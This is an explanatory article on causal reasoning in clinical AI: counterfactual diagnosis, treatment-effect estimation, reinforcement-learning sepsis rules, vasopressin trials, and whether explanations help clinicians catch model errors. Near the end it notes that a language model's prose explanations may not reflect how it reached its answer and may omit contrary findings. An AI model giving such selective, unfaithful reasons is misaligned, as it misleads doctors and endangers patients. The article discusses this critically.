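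Their program ranks diseases by a counterfactual instead. One of their two measures, *expected disablement*, is the number of the patient's symptoms we would expect to disappear if we cured only that disease. Suppose a patient has three symptoms, a 30% chance of emphysema and a 20% chance of angina (these numbers are invented). If emphysema causes none of the symptoms, it scores zero. If angina, when present, causes two of them on average, it scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and ranks first. The other measure counts the symptoms we would expect to remain if the disease were their only possible cause, and it gave almost identical results.

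As with Ruth's tablets, data alone can't settle what would have happened to a patient, so Richens and colleagues had to assume how diseases produce symptoms. Doctors and epidemiologists supplied the numbers for a network of hundreds of diseases, risk factors and symptoms. Each disease a patient has may independently cause each of its symptoms, and a symptom appears if at least one disease causes it. The network assumes that a disease never prevents a symptom. If angina fails to cause chest pain 30% of the time and acid reflux fails to cause it 60% of the time, a patient with both has an 82% chance of chest pain (1 − 0.3 × 0.6).

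A separate panel of doctors wrote 1,671 test cases. Forty-four other doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of them, listing as many possible diseases as they liked, and the programs had to give lists of the same length. An answer counted as correct if the true disease was on the list.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors, on average | 71.40% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.52% |
| Counterfactual ranking | 77.26% |

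Both rankings used the same network, so the gain of almost five percentage points came entirely from ranking diseases by counterfactuals instead of by probability. The counterfactual ranking scored higher than 32 of the doctors, tied with one and scored lower than 11. (The paper's text gives the last number as 12, but that would make 45 doctors instead of 44.) The counterfactual ranking helped most with rare diseases and with the lower places on the list. For the single most likely disease, it was only 2.5% more accurate than ranking by probability.

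The matched lists address a criticism of an earlier test by the same company, Babylon Health, which made a symptom-checking chatbot. *Paper Review* (2018) had said it would be unfair to give the software three guesses and the doctors one. But written cases still favour this method. A doctor who invents a patient with angina starts from the disease and lists the symptoms it causes, which is also how the network works. Real patients leave things out and have symptoms that no disease on the list explains.

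Richens and colleagues all worked for Babylon. Their paper listed the company as an affiliation but declared no competing interests, a statement they corrected in an *Author Correction* (2021). According to notes released with the code and reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the company never deployed the tested model. The experiment shows that counterfactual ranking can produce more accurate diagnoses from a given disease network on written test cases, but it provides no evidence about real patients or about doctors who use such a program.

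### What causes are good for when the aim is only to predict

A hospital that only wants to predict should not drop a feature just because it isn't a cause. If it did, Ruth's score would lose her fever, her crackles and her low oxygen, and keep only her age. The clinicians whom Yang and colleagues interviewed would be right to object if the team treated the features in a prediction as a list of things to fix, but their rule would also exclude most of the signs doctors use for diagnosis.

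Knowing the causes is more useful for working out when a prediction will fail. In the pneumonia project, someone who knew that asthma led to intensive care, and that intensive care improved survival, would have known that the low predicted risk would not hold for patients sent home. In *Causality in digital medicine*, a researcher describes networks that treated bandages as a sign of malignant skin lesions. Bandaging depends on staff habits, so a developer has reason to remove that shortcut before it causes errors at a clinic with different habits.

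A diagram can also show what else to measure. The cough became misleading at hospital B because infections were more common there. If both hospitals tested for infection and the model included the result, a smoker with a cough and no infection would have the same probability of cancer at either hospital. The developers could then keep cough as a feature, which was the better predictor.

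## When must a model predict the effect of treatment instead of the outcome?

To plan staffing or tell a family what to expect, a hospital only needs to know what will probably happen. More often, it wants a prediction to help decide whom to treat. It then needs to know the effect of treatment, because the patient most likely to do badly isn't always the one treatment would help most.

Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients with pneumonia. Omar is 84 and has advanced cancer. Grace is 45 and has asthma.

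| | Risk of death on the ward | Risk of death in intensive care | Deaths avoided per 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| Grace | 15% | 3% | 12 |

A model that predicts death ranks Omar first, but the bed would prevent six times as many deaths among patients like Grace as among patients like Omar. The model may also underestimate her risk if most earlier patients like her got intensive care, as happened with asthma patients in the Pittsburgh data.

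Ranking patients by risk works when treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. If intensive care cut every risk by a fifth, Omar's would fall by 14 percentage points and Grace's by 3, so the patient at higher risk would also benefit more. Doctors rely on a similar assumption when they offer cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. But someone must first establish that the proportion is roughly constant, which can't be done with a model that only predicts outcomes.

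### Estimating an outcome that nobody saw

Statisticians write Y(1) for a patient's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) for the same patient's outcome without it. These are *potential outcomes*, and the effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient, so researchers estimate an average over patients who share the features X:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

Counting death as 1 and survival as 0, this effect is 0.03 − 0.15 = −0.12 for Grace. It is the average effect among people whose records look like hers, although people often call it an individual effect. An ordinary outcome model estimates E[Y | X], which mixes patients who got the treatment with patients who didn't.

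Estimating the effect from hospital records takes three assumptions:

- *No unmeasured confounding.* Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have done with or without it. This fails if a doctor sends a patient to intensive care because she looks grey and exhausted, and nobody writes that down.
- *Overlap.* Every kind of patient has some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. This fails for patients who can't breathe without a ventilator. They all go to intensive care, so the records contain nobody like them on an ordinary ward.
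- *Consistency.* The treatment in the records is the one whose effect we want to know. This fails if "intensive care" covers both a unit with one nurse per patient and an overflow ward that opened during an epidemic.

A developer can check overlap by counting patients but, as with the causal diagram, can't use the records to rule out a missing confounder.

One way to make the estimate is *inverse probability weighting*. Take the 1,000 invented pneumonia patients from earlier, whose doctors gave antibiotics through a drip to 300 of the 400 severely ill patients and 100 of the 600 mildly ill ones:

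1. Estimate each patient's chance of getting the drip. It is 75% for severe illness and about 17% for mild illness.
2. Give each patient who had the drip a weight of 1 divided by that chance. A severely ill patient counts as 1.33 patients, and a mildly ill one as 6.
3. Add up the weighted deaths. The 60 deaths among severely ill patients become 80, and the 2 among mildly ill patients become 12. That makes 92 deaths in a weighted total of 1,000 patients, or 9.2%.
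4. Do the same for tablets, using each patient's chance of getting tablets. The 30 deaths among severely ill patients become 120 and the 20 among mildly ill patients become 24, which makes 14.4%.
5. Subtract. The drip lowers the risk of death by 5.2 percentage points.

The formula for the third step is (1/n) Σ TᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ), where Tᵢ is 1 if patient i had the drip and 0 if not, and e(Xᵢ) is that patient's chance of having it. The weights make each treatment group resemble the whole population, and the answer matches the one we got by averaging over the severity groups.

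Real records describe patients by dozens of features instead of dividing them into two groups, so developers train a model to predict each patient's chance of treatment. They can then compare outcomes among similar patients to see how the effect varies. In this example, the drip prevents ten deaths per 100 severely ill patients and two per 100 mildly ill ones. When overlap is poor, some patients get extreme weights. A patient who had a 1% chance of the treatment she got counts as 100 people, so her death alone could change the result.

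### Designing the analysis as a trial

Weighting can't correct a badly designed comparison. Many researchers therefore begin by describing the randomised trial they would have run if they could. They specify who could join, which treatment plans they would compare, when they would assign patients to them, and when they would start counting deaths. Then they look for patients in the records who fit that description.

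Suppose 100 patients go into shock, and doctors treat it with a drug that does nothing. Ten patients die in the first six hours, before anyone has started the drug. Doctors then give it to 45 of the remaining 90, and nine patients die in each group of 45. An analyst who compares everyone who got the drug with everyone who didn't will find that 9 of 45 died with it (20%) and 19 of 55 without it (35%). The useless drug seems to save lives because patients had to survive six hours to receive it.

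This mistake could not occur in a real trial. If researchers assigned treatment at hour six, the ten patients who had already died would be in neither group, and the death rate would be 20% in both.

### How a harmful model can look accurate

A hospital that chooses treatments with an outcome model may also fail to notice the harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

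Here is the example with invented numbers for 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour:

| Six-month survival | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

For a model with a single yes/no feature, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 300 of the 500 who died had fast-growing ones, so both were 60%. Afterwards, 300 of the 400 survivors had slow-growing tumours (75%) and 400 of the 600 who died had fast-growing ones (67%). A hundred more patients died, but the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 because the decision based on the model harmed patients with fast-growing tumours, who it had predicted would do badly.

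A model can also help patients while its AUC falls. Say 500 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack, another 500 have a 10% risk, and neither group has been receiving treatment. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors use it to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, which prevents 100 heart attacks and lowers the AUC to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model even though it was helping patients.

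Comparing predicted probabilities with actual outcomes would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes, either because nobody's treatment changed or because it changed only where the treatment has no effect. Developers often respond to wrong probabilities by retraining the model on recent patients. Here, that would lower the prediction for fast-growing tumours to 20% and make withholding radiotherapy seem even more reasonable.

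The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes/no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, although doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC, in some cases by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme. Like the Pittsburgh team, they recommend a trial that randomises clinicians instead of patients. They advise developers who want to improve treatment decisions to predict either the outcome under each treatment or the treatment effect.

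### The AI Clinician

Omar and Grace needed a single decision, but many patients need a long series of them. In sepsis, for example, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors keep adjusting the patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Reinforcement learning* searches for a rule that covers the whole series of decisions and leads to the best final result.

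In 2018, a team led from Imperial College London used this method to build the AI Clinician from the records of intensive care patients. It works roughly as follows, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) and a critique by Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*:

1. Cut each patient's records into four-hour blocks, and sort the blocks into 750 *states* with similar measurements.
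2. Define 25 possible treatments by combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.
3. For every state and treatment, count how often patients moved on to each of the other states.
4. Give each patient a final score of +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying.
5. Start with any rule and work out the expected score from each state. Switch each state to the treatment with the best expected score, and repeat until no switch helps.

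A treatment that leaves blood pressure low for now can still be the best choice if it leads to states that usually end in survival. The finished rule recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given.

The team couldn't try the rule on patients, so it estimated the rule's value from patients whom doctors had already treated, using *weighted importance sampling*:

estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

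Gᵢ is the final score of patient i, and the weight wᵢ is larger when the patient's treatment matched the rule more closely. In the simplest version, one treatment that the rule would never give reduces a patient's weight to zero. Patients had about 14 blocks each on average, so if doctors had an even chance of matching the rule in each block, only about one patient in 16,000 would match it throughout. The estimate can therefore depend on a small, unusual group of patients.

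By this measure, the rule did much better than the doctors. But Jeter and colleagues pointed out that giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They blamed the weighting. Some very sick patients die despite good treatment, and those deaths lower the doctors' score. The same patients count for almost nothing in the score of a rule that would have treated them differently, so that score can leave out the hardest cases.

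They also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within one block. The block's summary may then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, which teaches the model to recommend the drug for people who don't need it. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version, it recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

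In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied that the no-drug score counts only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that this bias doesn't favour the AI Clinician, because its rule gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They added that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both kinds of drug, and that a single patient's chart is weak evidence. They agreed that four-hour blocks are coarse and said that the system was far from ready to direct treatment.

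The criticism of the rebuilt model is fair, because a different model trained on sicker patients can't show what the original would have done. The explanation of the no-drug score is less reassuring, since it means that the method's selection of patients can make a dangerous rule score higher than real doctors. The AI Clinician may avoid that error, but its high score could still come from an unusual selection of patients.

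Komorowski and colleagues also reported that simulated patients given the doctors' treatments died at almost the same rate as the real ones (22.47% against 22.5%), but this doesn't test whether the model can predict what happens under other treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment that the rule recommends. In the other 237, the evidence for that treatment came from very few patients, so overlap was weak.

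Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes a more basic mistake in research applying reinforcement learning to sepsis treatment. Shengpu Tang and colleagues examined a decade of these papers and found that the large majority, including some of their own, had misaligned the data in time, so that a model sometimes used a later event to predict an earlier one. The test data had the same misalignment, which hid the problem. In simulations, models with this flaw recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and didn't reduce deaths, whereas corrected models reduced them by 8–10%.

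### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In septic shock, the severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, doctors begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin, but it is unclear when they should add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to decide every hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the model's rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

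| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Typical time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Typical norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which the doctor's choice matched the rule with hours in which it didn't, using inverse probability weighting to adjust for differences between patients. The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when the two matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

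This study is more careful than a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients because it measures time from the start of shock and treats each hour as a new decision, but it still needs the same three assumptions. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. A patient whose infected gallbladder is removed within hours has better prospects than one with an abscess that nobody can find, and this difference could also affect which drugs doctors choose.

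The researchers calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. It would need to be linked by a ratio of about 1.46 to both following the rule and the risk of death. A link that strong seems plausible for something as important as controlling the infection.

The result also depended on design choices. The main model discounted future rewards by 1% an hour, so an outcome 48 hours away kept 62% of its value. With a discount of 5% an hour, the same outcome kept about 9%, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, and the confidence interval included no effect. The association also lost statistical significance with two-hour blocks, and when every part of the reward had equal weight. At one hospital group, adjusting for hospital and intensive care unit characteristics gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval that just reached 1. Both odds ratios still favour the rule,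 but the size of any benefit is much less certain than it appears from the headline figure.

Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin also give reason for doubt. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading such studies, cites a pooled analysis in which drugs of this type lowered the risk of death by about 5%, with a range from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. It recommends caution because the benefit in OVISS is larger than those trials suggest. Timing could explain part of the gap. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes a trial of 778 patients in which vasopressin didn't reduce deaths overall, but 26.5% of the less severely ill patients died with it, compared with 35.7% without it. But subgroup results like this often disappear when tested directly.

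### What trials had shown by late 2026

Neither rule appears to have gone through a randomised trial by late 2026. Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre that backed the AI Clinician, said the next step was to try it in British hospitals. The protocol for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) describes a "passive evaluation" in working intensive care units, and FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists it as an observational study with 15 planned participants. Such a study can show whether the software runs and how its advice compares with doctors' choices, but not whether the advice saves lives. A follow-up study would run the system in real time, but MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* still listed it in 2026 as not yet recruiting.

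Researchers keep producing new rules but still tend to test them on old records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) presented a rule for steroid doses based on two existing databases. *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) discusses VentPilot, a rule for ventilator settings published in October 2026. Patients whose care resembled VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011, but nobody had assigned any of them to care guided by VentPilot.

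The most relevant trial tested the timing of vasopressin without using a learned rule. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched between two strategies, and each patient was assigned to the one their hospital was using at the time. One strategy recommended vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other recommended it at 0.4 µg/kg/min.

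The trial included 3,959 patients. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that 31.8% died within 28 days under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concludes in Infosalus' *Sepsis* that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's shock worsens before adding vasopressin.

The typical doses at which doctors started vasopressin were 0.14 and 0.34 µg/kg/min, so the two strategies differed much as the OVISS rule and ordinary practice do. The result is therefore evidence against starting vasopressin earlier in general, which is the lesson many readers might take from OVISS. Doctors could depart from the strategy, which could have hidden a modest benefit. Among the patients whose treatment was most likely to differ, 68% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 43% under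 the late one.

The trial doesn't show whether the OVISS rule works, because the rule also bases the start time on the patient's blood tests, organ function and time in shock. The rule could still help if it identifies the patients who gain from an early start. But it recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, so most of any benefit would have to come from choosing the right hour to start. Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before clinicians use it at the bedside.

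## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

A randomised trial can show that a model helps patients on average, but the model will still be wrong about some of them, and hospitals rely on the doctor to notice. Ruth's doctor could notice an error in the four-line score because she could see that two of the five points depended on a finger clip. A black box would give her only the 62% and perhaps a post-hoc explanation. Accepting the 62% even though other evidence shows it is wrong would be *automation bias*. People who favour explanations hope that explanations will protect her from this bias.

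### What a doctor could do with a reason

*Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that doctors benefit from knowing why a model made a recommendation. They can assess the reasons, weigh them against their own view, and decide whether to change it. If Ruth's doctor suspects heart failure but the model favours pneumonia because of crackles on one side, the doctor can go back and listen to the other lung. Doctors interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted to understand the AI's reasoning when it differed from their own assessment. One said that if he thought the AI was wrong, he would have to work out how to disprove it.

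Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current explanation methods can help clinicians judge whether a model is wrong about a single patient. They recommend rigorously testing the model on familiar and unfamiliar patients instead, and they caution against requiring explanations.

They accept that explanations can still be useful in bulk. If a developer looks at 1,000 heat maps and 400 of them highlight the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, she has found that the model is using a shortcut. A doctor sees only one map and, as with Ruth's X-ray, can't know what the network detected in the bright patch, so she falls back on her intuition. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding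 the black box better.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this applies mostly to images. A blood glucose reading, unlike a pixel, means something to a doctor on its own, and she can compare it with what else she knows about the patient. That seems right, but although she can check that the glucose is high, it is much harder to judge whether it should have raised the model's risk estimate by two percentage points or by twenty.

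Experiments can test whether explanations help, but not by measuring average accuracy alone. Suppose a model sorts 100 moles into melanoma and harmless and gets 80 right. A doctor accepts 70% of its outputs, whether they are right or wrong. When the model starts giving explanations, she finds them reassuring and accepts 80%.

| | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs she accepts | 56 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
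| Wrong outputs she rejects | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Moles she gets right | 62 | 68 |

Suppose explanations raise a clinician's accuracy by six points, although she catches fewer of the model's mistakes. She has only become more trusting, which raises her accuracy when the model is usually right. Researchers can't distinguish this added trust from better judgement if they show doctors only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation, which its researchers acknowledge.

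### Heat maps that pointed at the wrong thing

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave clinicians deliberately bad models. The university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part read cases of patients with respiratory failure, including X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

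According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it, and the model was biased in three of those six. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that the study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations as well and 231 to see none. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-rays.

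Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives approximately these results:

| | AI output only | AI output and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76% | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% | 64% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps reduced that loss by 2.3 points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant.

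The maps gave about as clear a warning as a heat map can. In one case, the patient did not have pneumonia, and the map highlighted bones instead of the lungs. Bone density indicates a person's age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. For instance, someone who takes a heat map as a hint about where to look might not realise that a highlighted collarbone is a reason to distrust the model.

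The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients than with cases on a screen, where a wrong answer harms nobody. But they might also have less time, and a real model's faults would probably be less obvious than those in the experiment.

### Dermatologists who trusted the AI more

Heat maps may be a poor kind of explanation. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tried a better one in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). Their system looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and calls the mole a melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. It names the features and outlines them on the photograph.

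In the study's three phases, clinicians diagnosed moles first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. In the table, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

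Most of the gain in accuracy came from the system's diagnosis. Accuracy was a further 0.9 points higher with explanations, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.34). But the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the system's decisions by about 18%.

With explanations, clinicians' agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points (95% CI −1.2 to 10.9). Agreement may not have changed, but a large improvement in spotting errors is unlikely. Clinicians also trusted the system about equally whether it was uncertain or confident. In the last phase, when they could see its uncertainty, their average trust score was 6.96 in uncertain cases and 6.95 in confident ones.

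Clinicians always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of their extra confidence. Those who regularly took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, gained slightly more from the explanations. Accuracy fell most in the group that rarely used dermoscopy. This fits the argument for critical engagement, since clinicians have to know what black dots at the edge should look like before they can tell that the system has misread them. It also means that explanations may be least useful to inexperienced clinicians, who most need help.

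A later experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave a somewhat better result. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each while a device tracked their eyes. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations, or about half an image per dermatologist, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The dermatologists also looked at more points of the image when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that they didn't simply defer to it. But as in the example of the 100 moles, higher accuracy could come from catching more of the AI's errors or from accepting more of its correct diagnoses.

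Results were similar for brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

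### What a feature contribution means

For models that use measurements instead of images, the usual explanation is a list of how much each feature contributed to the output. A common way to compute these contributions is with *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among its players. The software that applies them to models is called SHAP.

Take an invented model that predicts sepsis from two features, with a quarter of all patients in each box:

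| | Normal temperature | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 4% | 10% |
| Low blood pressure | 30% | 60% |

The average output is 26%. Iris, another invented patient, has a fever and low blood pressure, so her output is 60%. Shapley values divide the 34 points between 26% and 60% among her two features. They do this by revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order:

1. Reveal the blood pressure first. Patients with low blood pressure have an average output of 45%, so it adds 19 points. The fever then adds the other 15.
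2. Reveal the fever first. Patients with a fever have an average output of 35%, so it adds 9 points. The low blood pressure then adds the other 25.
3. Average the two orders. Low blood pressure gets (19 + 25)/2 = 22 points, and fever gets (15 + 9)/2 = 12.

In general, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the average output when we know only those features. Two features have two possible orders. Twenty have more than two quintillion, so software uses shortcuts or estimates. In an additive model, every order gives the same answer on the log-odds scale, and a doctor can read the contribution off the feature's curve.

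Iris's doctor sees "low blood pressure: +22". The 22 points describe only how the model's output depends on its inputs, so they would be the same whether sepsis or a new heart drug had lowered Iris's blood pressure. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, uses sepsis and low blood pressure to show how a doctor could misread such an explanation. Iris's doctor will be tempted to conclude that sepsis caused the drop, which would make treatment urgent. She may well be right, but the points don't identify the cause.

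The opposite mistake is to treat low blood pressure as a cause of sepsis rather than an effect, and to try to lower Iris's risk by correcting it. She may need a vasopressor, but like paracetamol for Ruth's fever, it would not treat the infection. If it brought her blood pressure back to normal, the model's output would fall from 60% to 10%, a drop of 50 points rather than the 22 given by the Shapley value. So the doctor can't use the Shapley value to predict how the output would change if this one feature were normal, let alone what would happen to Iris.

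Some explanation methods identify causes, but only causes of the model's output. CHAI describes a network that correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous, but one such method showed that the network had relied on the eyeball, which did not cause the tumour. Cinà and colleagues say an explanation has a causal interpretation only if the model itself is causal, like the treatment models that estimate an outcome under each option.

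Lists of contributions may not change what doctors do very much either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed two drugs for 16 patients on a computer. Seeing an AI's suggested doses shifted their prescriptions significantly, but adding a simple list of important features did not increase the effect. Whether a doctor called the explanations useful did not predict whether they had influenced that doctor's prescriptions, so hospitals can't find out if explanations work by asking the doctors who use them.

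### When the patients contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can learn from experience, without explanations, which AI outputs to distrust. In two experiments with 223 physicians, each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

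The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it did nothing for either. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to "high" patients | 89% | 78% |
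| Gave the drug to "low" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover and only 48% of the "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients got a drug that worked. To notice the problem, a physician had to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients. The radiotherapy model likewise seemed more accurate after doctors acted on it.

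That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment. The average physician treated about 11 of the 30 "low" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% recovered whether or not they were treated. That is decent evidence that the drug was useless, yet the physicians rated it 47. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway, so the AI's labels explain the 20-point gap between the two groups' ratings but not the whole mistake.

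The experiments can't show that physicians trust an AI's label more than a colleague's, because nobody saw the same labels from a human. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to the labels may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested. Their ratings after 60 patients are harder to defend. In a real hospital the feedback would be slower and less clear, although doctors would know far more about each patient. Because the AI gave no reasons, the study is evidence about learning from outcomes rather than about explanations.

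### Reasons in fluent prose

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which people can read without special training. But it produces these explanations by generating likely text, as it does the answer, so they may not describe how it reached that answer. They are best treated as another kind of post-hoc explanation.

Suppose a language model reads Ruth's notes and recommends treating pneumonia, citing her fever, her low oxygen and the crackles on one side. Her doctor confirms all three, but the explanation leaves out her swollen ankles, which point to heart failure. A doctor who checks only the cited findings will become more confident in a wrong diagnosis. A written explanation has one advantage over a heat map, which is that it makes claims a doctor can check and find false. If it mentions a blood test that Ruth never had, her doctor can look it up and catch the error.

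Results from heat maps may not apply to prose explanations. The experiment with dermatologists is a closer comparison because its explanations also used medical vocabulary, and in that experiment trust rose much more clearly than accuracy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a broader 2026 review of medical AI, found that clinicians performed substantially worse when the AI was wrong and often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as they should, but in some studies they made clinicians accept more wrong advice.

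### Would another design work better?

One popular proposal is to make the doctor record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. If she has already written "heart failure" and the AI's label is "pneumonia", she has to resolve the disagreement. Vinas and colleagues mention this option, but in their experiments the AI's label always came first. Agudo and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, compared the two orders outside medicine. Participants judged the guilt of fictional defendants, and wrong AI advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before deciding for themselves.

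Medical studies that use this order often can't show whether it helps. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians proposed a plan for a simulated patient with chest pain and also worked with an AI system, but the trial randomised only whether the patient in the video was a white man or a Black woman. To test whether commitment protects against bad advice, a trial would have to randomise the order and include wrong recommendations. It would also have to count the correct recommendations that doctors rejected, because doctors who have committed to a diagnosis may defend it too stubbornly.

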